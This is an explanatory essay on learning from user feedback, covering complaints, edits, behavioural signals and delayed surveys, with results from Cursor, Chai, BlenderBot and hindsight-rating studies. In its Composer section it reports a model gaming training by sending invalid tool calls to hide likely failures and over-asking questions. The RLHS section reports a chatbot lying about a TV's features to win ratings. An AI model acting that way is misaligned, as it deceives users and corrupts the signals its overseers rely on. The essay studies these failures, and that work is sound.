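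*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that complaints are valuable but that the automatic judges researchers use to compare answers miss their value. The study collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and again had a large and a small model revise the answers, with and without the complaint. The large model resolved 89% of the issues with the complaint and 70% without it, while the small model resolved 53% and 26%. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions, it more often chose the one written without the complaint.

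In the decisive cases, where only the revision guided by the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The team's explanation is that models revising without a complaint make more of their changes to tone and formatting, which judges favor, and that a model that fails to find an error in its own answer is also worse at detecting that another answer has fixed it.

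The figures for real users are weaker evidence than they look. An automatic judge decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and when human annotators checked 63 of its verdicts, their agreement with it was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same verdicts determined which cases counted as decisive, so in some of them the preferred answer may really have been better. The measure also favors revisions guided by complaints, because it is based on whether the answer did what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisers knew what that was. Even following a mistaken complaint counts as resolving the issue.

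The experiment with deliberately damaged answers is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and annotators agreed well with the automatic verdicts (kappa 0.81). In the decisive cases, the judge chose the repaired answer 81% of the time for the small model but only 55% for the large one. Automatic judges seem to miss corrections of errors that strong models can't find alone, but it is less clear how often this happens in real conversations.

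This blind spot can't settle the dispute, because the paper includes no model training. It may explain why a reward model in Liu and colleagues' study scored the rewrites guided by complaints no higher. It explains the losses on WildBench less well, since the trained models were answering new questions there, with no hidden complaint for the judge to overlook. Jin and colleagues' gains suggest a more likely explanation, which is that complaints contain useful information about what a particular user wanted, but careless training turns it into a rule for everyone.

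### Corrections for everyone and personal wishes

The missing database condition is a mistake no matter who asks, but the vegan recipe is a personal preference. Before testing complaints from real users, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether addressing each one would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It kept the 47.9% it judged to be general. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions, judged 86% correct and 7% incorrect, and couldn't assess the rest. If a developer trained on the complaints without a filter, about half would push the default model toward something only some users want.

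Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose training on both kinds, but differently. Their method first splits each message into single points, because one message can contain a correction, a preference and a new request. It then compares each point with the original request. Let V be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the request, and V_c the answers in V that also satisfy point c:

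- If V_c = V, every good answer already has to satisfy the point, so it is a requirement. Deleting only the inactive accounts is one.
- If V_c contains some of the answers in V but not all, the point is a refinement. The user might want to see how many accounts the command will delete before running it.
- If the point is unclear, conflicts with the request or concerns something else, such as an email to the deleted users, the model shouldn't learn from it.

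Qwen3-8B classified the points from 15,000 real examples as requirements (19.4%), refinements (42.9%) or unusable (37.7%). These shares aren't directly comparable with the 47.9%, which is a share of whole complaints.

Requirements change the model's default behavior through a version of the distillation method above. Li and colleagues chose distillation over rewriting because a model that rewrites an answer tends to change things nobody complained about. Refinements train a separate add-on that reads the request and the draft answer, then either keeps the draft or suggests a change. If it suggests a change, the main model revises the draft once.

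In tests with the 14-billion-parameter model Ministral 3, treating the two kinds of feedback separately gave a win rate of 66.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 64.6% when both kinds changed the default model. The IFEval scores were 69.7% and 67.6%, respectively. Teaching the add-on when to leave a draft unchanged had a larger effect. When its training left out examples of drafts to keep, the IFEval score fell to 57.6%, probably because the add-on kept making changes that broke the user's instructions.

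On new requests from real users, the full method raised the model's win rate against the logged answers by only about one percentage point. Li and colleagues point to the quality of the feedback as an explanation. Feedback that was relevant, specific and actionable, and that explained the problem, appeared in 50.4% of the real tasks and 97.0% of the tasks with simulated users. Results from simulated users, including the rapid adaptation to one person's taste, may therefore overstate the gains from real users' feedback.

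The add-on also can't learn facts about individual users. It can learn that people often want a preview before deleting data, but not that a particular user is vegan. For that, a product needs to store information about each user. Jin and colleagues had a model summarize each person's earlier conversations and used the summary in training. Also giving the trained model a summary when it answered raised its win rate on personalization from 54.6% to 62.5%, while its win rate on following instructions fell from 45.5% to 44.5%. Based on the summaries, about 50% of 5,000 WildChat users seemed to prefer detailed answers and 36% concise ones, so one default can't suit everyone.

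### Too few critiques, and mistaken ones

Users often correct a model in conversation, so the objection that few users write feedback applies mainly to comment boxes. A large company would have far more corrections than it could use. Estimates of how common they are depend on the definition. Peng and colleagues found a clear verdict in 18% of follow-up messages in WildChat. Jin and colleagues, who also counted users refining their requests, found feedback in 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of follow-ups. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%.

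Praise is scarce, making up about 1% of messages in both studies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset overrepresents dissatisfied users. A developer who learned only from complaints could train away behavior that most users liked but never mentioned. Corrections also miss users who give up, users who don't notice the error, and users who fix it themselves, though their edits may also be a signal. In the database example, the user might add the missing condition without reporting it, or might write "this deletes everything" only after running the command.

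Mistaken critiques are a more serious problem, because a model that follows them can get worse. Users object to proper refusals, as the 572 corrected labels show. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for giving in to requests it should have refused. None of the experiments above measured how often a model gives up a correct answer because a user wrongly disputes it, so the size of the risk is unknown.

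The damage from a wrong correction would depend on the training method. Suppose a user insists that the condition in a correct DELETE command is unnecessary. If the rewriting model removes it, imitation teaches the dangerous command, and DPO also teaches the model to avoid the safe one. A reward model would learn to score a good answer low, though other users' reactions might outweigh this. With distillation, a model that stays confident in the condition after reading the complaint learns almost nothing, because its probabilities barely change. If the model tends to agree with users, training turns that tendency into its default behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless from hostile feedback, and suggest adding principles to the instruction that introduces the user's message.

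Jin and colleagues' results show that filters help, but filters can also discard useful critiques. A reward model may reject a sound correction because it can't detect the error, which is also why the automatic judge overlooked repaired answers. Such corrections are the most valuable because they give the model new information. A filter based on human preferences may also let through requests for flattery.

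Developers should, where possible, check a disputed claim against something outside the model. They can run both database commands on a test copy and count the accounts that remain, or look up a disputed dose in a medical reference. Tayal and colleagues note that such checks work only where a reliable test exists, and that a model can still misread the cause of a failure. No reliable test exists for a complaint that career advice was too cautious, so developers can either treat it as a personal preference or wait to learn how the decision turned out.

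## Signals read from user behavior

Users who never rate or criticize an answer still do something with it. The table lists seven behavioral signals, starting with those most closely tied to whether the answer was useful:

| Action | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a draft or code for weeks | It does its job | Nobody has looked at it since |
| Editing a draft before using it | The draft was close, and the changes show its faults | The user learned something new or changed their mind |
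| Accepting a code suggestion | It looked right at a glance | The user wanted to try it out |
| Copying an answer | The user plans to use it | The user is pasting it elsewhere to check it |
| Regenerating an answer | It fell short | The user liked it and wants another |
| Continuing to chat | The conversation is worth the time | The answer was incomplete |
| Returning the next day | The product helped | Habit, or yesterday's problem is still there |

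The actions at the top concern a particular piece of text, and the user loses something if that text is wrong. A return visit, by contrast, depends on the whole product and on what else happened that day. The best signals are available only when the answer is something people keep, such as code or a letter. A job-seeker who only asked for advice leaves no draft behind, so the company has to rely on the actions at the bottom.

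### Solved or abandoned

If the job-seeker stops typing after the chatbot's second answer, they may have what they need or they may have given up, and the conversation log can look the same either way. Nearby actions sometimes help distinguish the two. Copying a letter suggests success, while rewording one question three times and then going silent suggests failure.

Conversation length is just as ambiguous. In June 2026 data from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, or proposed code change, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests from the one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. By these figures, roughly 22% of one-turn conversations and at least 47% of long ones ended in merged code. This difference may reflect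 the type of task rather than the quality of the agent's work, if developers use single turns for quick questions and more turns for tasks that need a code change.

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that users' ratings of one social chatbot rose with the length of their messages up to about 12 characters and then fell. The chatbot often asked questions with short answers and handled long replies badly, so talkative users may have had a worse experience. Researchers studying a different set of chatbots had found that longer messages went with higher ratings. A company therefore has to check how an action relates to user satisfaction in its own product before training on it.

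### Rewarding replies

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested selecting a chatbot's answers by the replies they were likely to get. They used 3.1 million messages from users of Meta's BlenderBot, a small chatbot by today's standards. For each kind of reply, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether an answer would get it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate answers, and the classifier picked one.

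Crowdworkers compared the results with the original chatbot's answers, and a language model checked the answers for unwanted behavior. The win margin is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

| How the answer was picked | Win margin | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | (baseline) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
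| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Reply of 5 or more words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Same, and not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Same, and positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Same, and joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any reply worked worst. Crowdworkers didn't prefer the resulting answers, and more of these were controversial, possibly because provocative answers draw replies. Selecting for long replies gave the largest win margin but also more unfriendly answers, perhaps because angry users can write long replies too. The percentages are consistent with about 200 answers per version. If that is the sample size, the rise in unfriendly answers from 9% to 12.5% could be chance, but the halving of controversial answers under the joy signal probably isn't.

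Using joy as a signal also has drawbacks. Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy could also keep a chatbot from discussing injustice or other serious matters. Users also won't reply with joy when told that a mole could be melanoma, even if the warning is useful.

The team also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would send in the conversation, but couldn't train a classifier that did it well. One answer may have too little influence on when a conversation ends.

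### Longer chats and more return visits

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on the companion app Chai, with real users and a month of follow-up. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, they trained reward models on what users did after each message and used the models to pick the best of four candidate replies. To predict whether a conversation would continue, they labeled the last message or messages before the user left as bad and all earlier ones as good. A satisfying farewell therefore got the same label as a reply that drove the user away.

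A second reward model predicted whether the user would leave a reply alone instead of regenerating it, and a third predicted both events together. The team randomly assigned new users to these versions or to a baseline without a reward model:

| Event predicted by the reward model | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
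| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version selected only for continuation produced the longest chats and the smallest gain in retention. Selecting to avoid regenerations barely lengthened chats but brought back about twice as many extra users, probably because a user who regenerates is rejecting a particular reply, whereas people stop chatting for many reasons, some unrelated to the reply. The difference between the last two retention figures is within the margin of error.

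Because users were assigned at random, this is better evidence than the correlation between hearts and retention at Meta. It shows that selecting replies on a behavioral signal can cause people to come back. But Irvine and colleagues wanted to build an engaging product and measured nothing else about the users, so the experiment can't show whether the extra visits were good for them. Nie and colleagues kept a similar prediction out of the reward for Meta's AI characters.

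Users also react to things other than the answer, such as how quickly it arrives. When the Chai team added one second of delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. If better answers take longer to generate, a developer who ignores speed could conclude that users dislike the better answers.

### Training on the Tab key

Cursor's code editor has a Tab feature that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it on screen. The programmer quickly decides whether to accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains on these decisions. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time.

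A simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model gets a higher expected reward by showing a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. For a different threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, reportedly had a separate filter in 2022 that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when not to show a suggestion.

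Cursor records whether users accept or reject each suggestion it shows, so it can train on those responses directly. Meta needed a reward model because its users rarely gave heart reactions. Cursor's training method requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers had fewer interruptions. If they had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

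Not pressing Tab is harder to interpret than pressing it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of this kind that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does anything other than press Tab, or doesn't press it within 10 seconds. The system therefore records a rejection when a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion.

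### Accepted code and code that lasts

Pressing Tab shows that a suggestion looked right at a glance, but the programmer may delete it a minute later, after running the code. Acceptance also favors easy suggestions. Under the simplified reward above, a closing bracket with a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 35% chance earns 0.10, even though the function could save far more work. Cursor's actual reward accounts for size. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimized Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, and that count rose by 20% with a new model.

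Whether code survives is a stronger test because the programmer has had time to run it and find its faults. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate" for its coding agent, the share of the agent's changes still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. The company also trains Composer, the model behind the agent, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

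Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties. At first, the training system discarded examples in which the model called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count. It also learned to ask too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Training on hearts had the opposite effect on Meta's chatbot, which asked too few questions.

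Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, since real users are trying to get things done. This holds for faults users can see, such as an agent that stops editing, but a security hole can remain in a codebase for years. A company may also delete good code because it dropped the feature.

Acceptance and survival are also weaker signals if nobody reads the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. For those users, an accepted change no longer reflects a person's judgment, and code may survive only because no one has looked at it.

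### What an edit teaches

Suppose the chatbot drafts "I am thrilled to accept your offer" and the job-seeker changes it to "I am pleased to accept your offer, starting March 1". This edit gives the developer a corrected text and a sign of the user's effort, here one word replaced and three added. The usual measure of that effort is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Edit distance doesn't measure how important a change is, since correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg may change a single token, while making a letter friendlier may change dozens.

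In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used people's edits to work out what they wanted, and measured progress by how much they edited. After each substantial edit, a language model describes a preference that would explain it, such as "restrained, professional tone". When the user makes a new request, the system finds the most similar past situations and adds their preferences to the chatbot's instructions. The model's weights don't change, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

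When GPT-4 simulated the user, this method reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The simulated user wanted a different style for each kind of document, and a version that inferred one preference for all of them did worse on summaries than no learning. In a small test, three people edited summaries to match preferences they had been given. They left 60% of the summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the chatbot had been told the true preference.

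The same edits can also train the model's weights. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three options:

- Fine-tune the model to write the edited text.
- Treat the edited text as preferred to the draft and train with DPO.
- Train a model to predict the edit cost, then use reinforcement learning to reduce it.

They tested the first two, again with simulated users. Imitation works well if users fix everything and poorly if they fix only what bothers them most, because the model then copies half-corrected text. For summaries, the untrained model's answers needed edits equal to about 95% of their length. Imitation cut this to 54% with thorough users, but only to 93% with users who made partial fixes. DPO cut it to 83% with partial fixes but raised it to 108% with thorough ones. Training on both losses brought the figures down to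 21% and 36%. For emails, however, DPO alone did as well as the combined training or better.

Users also add facts the model couldn't have known, such as the job's March 1 start date. A model trained to imitate that edit may begin inventing start dates. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 45% of clinicians' edited notes in a sample of 30,000 encounters contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. A doctor may have examined the patient again or spoken to a colleague.

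The team couldn't release those notes, so it ran its training experiment on public hospital records and had GPT-5.5 simulate edits based on summaries written by clinicians. After training on the raw edits, three small models wrote summaries that covered more of what clinicians had included but were less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The team then had GPT-5.5 check each edit against the records and undo the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented invented content. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for 10 patients and found that those from the model trained on filtered edits were at least as well supported as the original model's in nine cases. Separating general improvements from personal taste was much harder, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits.

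An unedited draft is weaker evidence of what a user wants than an edited one. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. The writers edited much less often, and made smaller changes, than the researchers expected. Some paragraphs may have already matched the writer's opinion, but some writers probably settled for something close enough. A developer who counts every unedited draft as a success can't distinguish these two cases.

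### Are actions more honest than ratings?

The argument for behavioral signals is that people don't produce them for an audience. A user may give a useless answer a thumbs up to be polite, but is unlikely to keep broken code for that reason. Misra and colleagues add that users have a stake in their own edits because they need the result. Explicit ratings can reveal little. On Chai, users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the messages they rated, and selecting replies for a predicted four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. But conversation length is itself a behavioral signal, so this test can't show that ratings were worse evidence of what users valued.

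A common objection to using behavioral signals is that behavior reflects impulse and habit. In the two-selves model, a user can keep going long after a session has stopped being worthwhile, even though each extra minute of use is sincere. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion can become a reflex, and a nightly chat with an AI companion can become a routine the user would like to break.

Both sides are right about different actions. A user who keeps code after running it has time to change their mind and is worse off if the code is bad, but neither is true of a user who just sends one more message. The two chatbot experiments fit this distinction. Selecting for any reply made BlenderBot more provocative, and selecting for continued conversation brought back fewer Chai users than selecting to avoid regenerations.

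Even a demanding, deliberate action depends on what the user believes at the time. The Claude users who apparently acted on conspiracy theories were sincere and sometimes sacrificed a great deal. A system that treated their actions as feedback would have counted the advice as a success.

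## Follow-up surveys and judgments made in hindsight

Ratings and actions both depend on what the user believes at the time, so one way to get better feedback is to wait until the user knows more. Three months after changing jobs, the job-seeker can report what the commute and remote-work policy are actually like. By then, though, they may have forgotten what the chatbot recommended.

### An immediate rating is partly a forecast

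When the job-seeker presses thumbs up, the new job hasn't started, so the rating depends on how they expect it to go. Much of that expectation came from the chatbot. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can therefore earn better ratings either by giving better advice or by making users more optimistic about its advice.

They separate the two with a pair of definitions. Let z be the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, and let s be the state of the world, including facts the user doesn't know. U(s, z) is how well things go, on average, for a user who acts on z when the world is in state s. Then

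foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the user's own beliefs about s

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over an estimate of s made independently of the answer.

The answer affects z in both cases, as it should, because advice is meant to change what people do. In the foresight value, the answer also changes the beliefs used to judge the result.

One of the study's shopping conversations shows the difference. A customer wants the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. TV B costs $1,010, and the product data doesn't give its resolution. TV C costs $1,438 and does have 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. Suppose there is an even chance that B really has 8K. A TV without 8K scores −1, and a TV with 8K scores the lowest price of any 8K set divided by the price paid:

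| What the chatbot tells the customer | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K (the customer is now 95% sure) | B | 0.90 | 0 |
| C has 8K, and B's resolution isn't listed | C | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Training on immediate ratings would favor the false answer.

Collecting hindsight ratings from real customers would be slow and would mean letting thousands of people buy the wrong TV, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a language model then generates what happens next. The rater sees this outcome before giving a rating, and developers train the chatbot on the ratings. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it works independently of the chatbot's answer. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.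 The simulator will still make mistakes, but the chatbot's wording can't cause them.

That argument applies to persuasion but not to every kind of error. If a simulator always predicts that employers keep their promises, advice to trust an employer will turn out well in every simulation, however the chatbot phrases it. A model trained this way would learn to give that advice.

### From simulated shoppers to 200 people

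Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, but the user had to ask for them. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B for the users, raters and simulator, and trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per setting.

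For shopping, reinforcement learning on Llama 2 7B gave these results, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and a utility of 0 for buying nothing:

| What the rater knew | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| The outcome, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The outcome, simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned nearly perfect scores while leaving customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The small simulator did almost as well as the large one, which supports the claim that independence matters more than accuracy, at least in this task. Immediate ratings also rose while utility fell in the restaurant and course settings. When Llama 3 8B was trained only on shopping, its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with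 hindsight feedback and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings.

The team then recruited 200 people, 100 for each of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. After they rated the service, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The team used that choice to measure regret.

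| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference in immediate ratings is well within the range expected by chance, so an A/B test based on them would have shown no significant difference between the versions. For the version trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

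This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide deception, but the task was much simpler than most decisions people seek advice about. Participants finished in about five minutes, spent no money of their own, and may not have wanted a TV. The researchers decided what counted as a good purchase and told buyers the truth straight afterward, so nobody had time to forget the conversation or blame something else. Whether it was wise to take a job, by contrast, doesn't depend on a single hidden feature. A simulator would have to invent the commute, the new manager and the job-seeker's feelings about both, and the study doesn't show whether those details would be accurate enough to be useful.

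Even in the shop, some faults went unnoticed in hindsight. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model and didn't mention a $770 one that also had them. During training, buyers learned only about the item they bought, so this customer would have found the right racks and been satisfied, without learning of the cheaper model.

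### Asking real users weeks later

Researchers who recontact chatbot users can learn about real outcomes, but other events in the meantime also affect those outcomes. In the UK AI Security Institute's randomized trial, described earlier, Luettgau and colleagues found that 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. In the control group, where the chatbot gave tips about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. The personal conversations therefore raised reported compliance by 16 percentage points. More than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice.

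Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers also asked in the survey, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but the gap was the same in the hobby group. The researchers point out that people who are ready to change their lives may follow advice and also feel better for other reasons.

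A single conversation may be too little to affect anyone's well-being. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People with the relationship-seeking versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They didn't find the chatbot more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better.

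Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies usually train on overestimate how much people will later approve of this behavior. Their results also depend heavily on the question asked. In week four, a company would see fading appeal if it asked "How engaging was it?" but growing success if it asked "Would you miss it?" About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

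Some effects of a chatbot don't show up in users' ratings of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Participants consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful than the others. But those who used it ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. The effect is small, and the team had registered the measure as exploratory. They also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery is likely to matter most.

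Probably none of these participants could have reported that the chatbot had made their friends less satisfying, because they couldn't know how they would have felt with the neutral version. The researchers could detect the effect because they had assigned chatbots at random and asked about friends as well as the chatbot. If a survey's only question were "Was the advice good?", the sycophantic model could keep scoring higher for as long as people used it.

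Dropout becomes a serious problem over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Only 439 users came back, and the researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout that is only as good as its model of who drops out. Users also weren't assigned to use companions, so lonelier people may have used the app more. One strength of the study is that it reached 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whom a survey shown inside the app would have missed.

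| Study | Started | Length of study | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | 2–3 weeks after one conversation | About 95% |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily use | 2,028 | Four weeks | 89% |
| Kirk and colleagues, one conversation | 1,506 | One month | 87% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks | 84.3% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 1,182 | About a year | 37.1% |

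Luettgau and colleagues paid participants £18 an hour for the follow-up, compared with £12 for the first session. A company that emails its ordinary users should expect far fewer to reply.

Later answers sometimes agree with early ones. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of people who had talked to a chatbot about a breakup reported a sudden insight that day, compared with 19.3% of a control group that only filled in a survey. Among those who answered a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. A company that repeatedly found such agreement for one type of conversation could reasonably rely on early ratings of those conversations.

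### Checking outcomes without asking

Sometimes researchers can measure the outcome directly. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of exercise-coaching chatbots in which an empathetic version tended to increase people's step counts, although weekly ratings of the two versions didn't consistently differ. Eighteen participants dropped out. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) tracked patients for three to six months after they used a healthcare chatbot. Access to the chatbot had no detectable effect on how often they sought care later, but its effect on diagnostic testing lasted. Such records don't depend on memory, but they can't show whether a patient is glad to have had the test.

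For most personal advice, no such record exists. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought this kind of guidance in about 6% of sampled conversations. The company acknowledges that transcripts don't show how people acted afterward and calls follow-up interviews a promising approach.

Surveying users at random would still miss rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, in 0.018% of conversations, which they consider a minimum. At that rate, a random survey of 10,000 users would reach about two such people. To study these cases, a company has to survey more of the people whose conversations looked risky, then give their answers less weight when estimating how common the harm is.

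### Why late answers can mislead

In 1991, Jon Krosnick described four steps in answering a survey question carefully: understanding the question, searching memory, combining the memories into a judgment, and fitting that judgment to the options offered. Many people put in less effort and give an answer that seems good enough, which Krosnick called satisficing. They may choose the first reasonable option, give every item the same score, or say they don't know. Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard or the person has little motivation or ability to answer it. "How helpful was the advice you received last month?" is a hard question, and a busy user has little motivation to answer it carefully.

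Another shortcut is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Krosnick and Stanley Presser reported in 2010 that, across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement while 42% disagreed with its opposite. The question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" encourages a yes. Asking whether the person feels better, worse or about the same avoids favoring one answer.

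Memory also fades unevenly. Users may remember that they resigned but not whether the idea came from the chatbot, a friend or themselves. People often fill such gaps with what seems plausible and with how they feel now, so someone enjoying the new job may remember the advice as better than it was. A company can reduce this problem by showing the original question and answer, if the user consents. It should show the exact text, because a summary written by the chatbot could make the advice look better than it was. For changes in mood, asking the same question before and after, as Luettgau and colleagues did, is safer than asking people how much they have changed.

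People also remember some moments of an experience better than others. In a study published in 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked 154 patients to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and to judge the whole procedure afterward. The patients' judgments closely followed their pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, while the length of the procedure made little difference, a pattern called the peak-end effect. In a later trial with Joel Katz, they left the instrument still for a short time at the end of some patients' procedures, which added a few minutes of milder discomfort. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. If memories of conversations work similarly, users may give a good rating a week later to an hour of muddled advice that ended warmly. Asking about a particular recommendation avoids some of this bias.

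Once people have acted, they have a reason to defend what they did. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, participants rated household appliances and chose one of two to keep. They then rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that such experiments can produce this shift even if nobody's attitude changes, because the choice reveals a preference that the first rating measured imperfectly. Later experiments that account for this have still tended to find an effect, though a smaller one. A job-seeker who has given up a secure post may likewise find it painful to conclude that the chatbot was wrong.

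The same tendency could favor chatbots that are better at getting people to act. In the UK study, giving the chatbot personal information raised reported compliance from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people who followed advice rated its effect about one point higher than those who didn't. If that entire point came from people justifying their choice, the personalized version would gain only about 0.04 points on average. The distortion would be much larger for a chatbot that pressured twice as many users into acting.

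Knowing the outcome also biases ratings, because people blame good decisions for bad luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people judged the same medical decision more favorably when the patient recovered than when the patient died, even though the doctor had the same information in both cases. A user whose new employer unexpectedly goes bankrupt may rate sound advice to take the job as bad. The survey can reduce this error by asking separately how things turned out and whether the outcome was predictable from the information the chatbot had.

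### Matching the delay and the wording to the question

The right delay depends on when the relevant facts appear and how soon people forget the advice:

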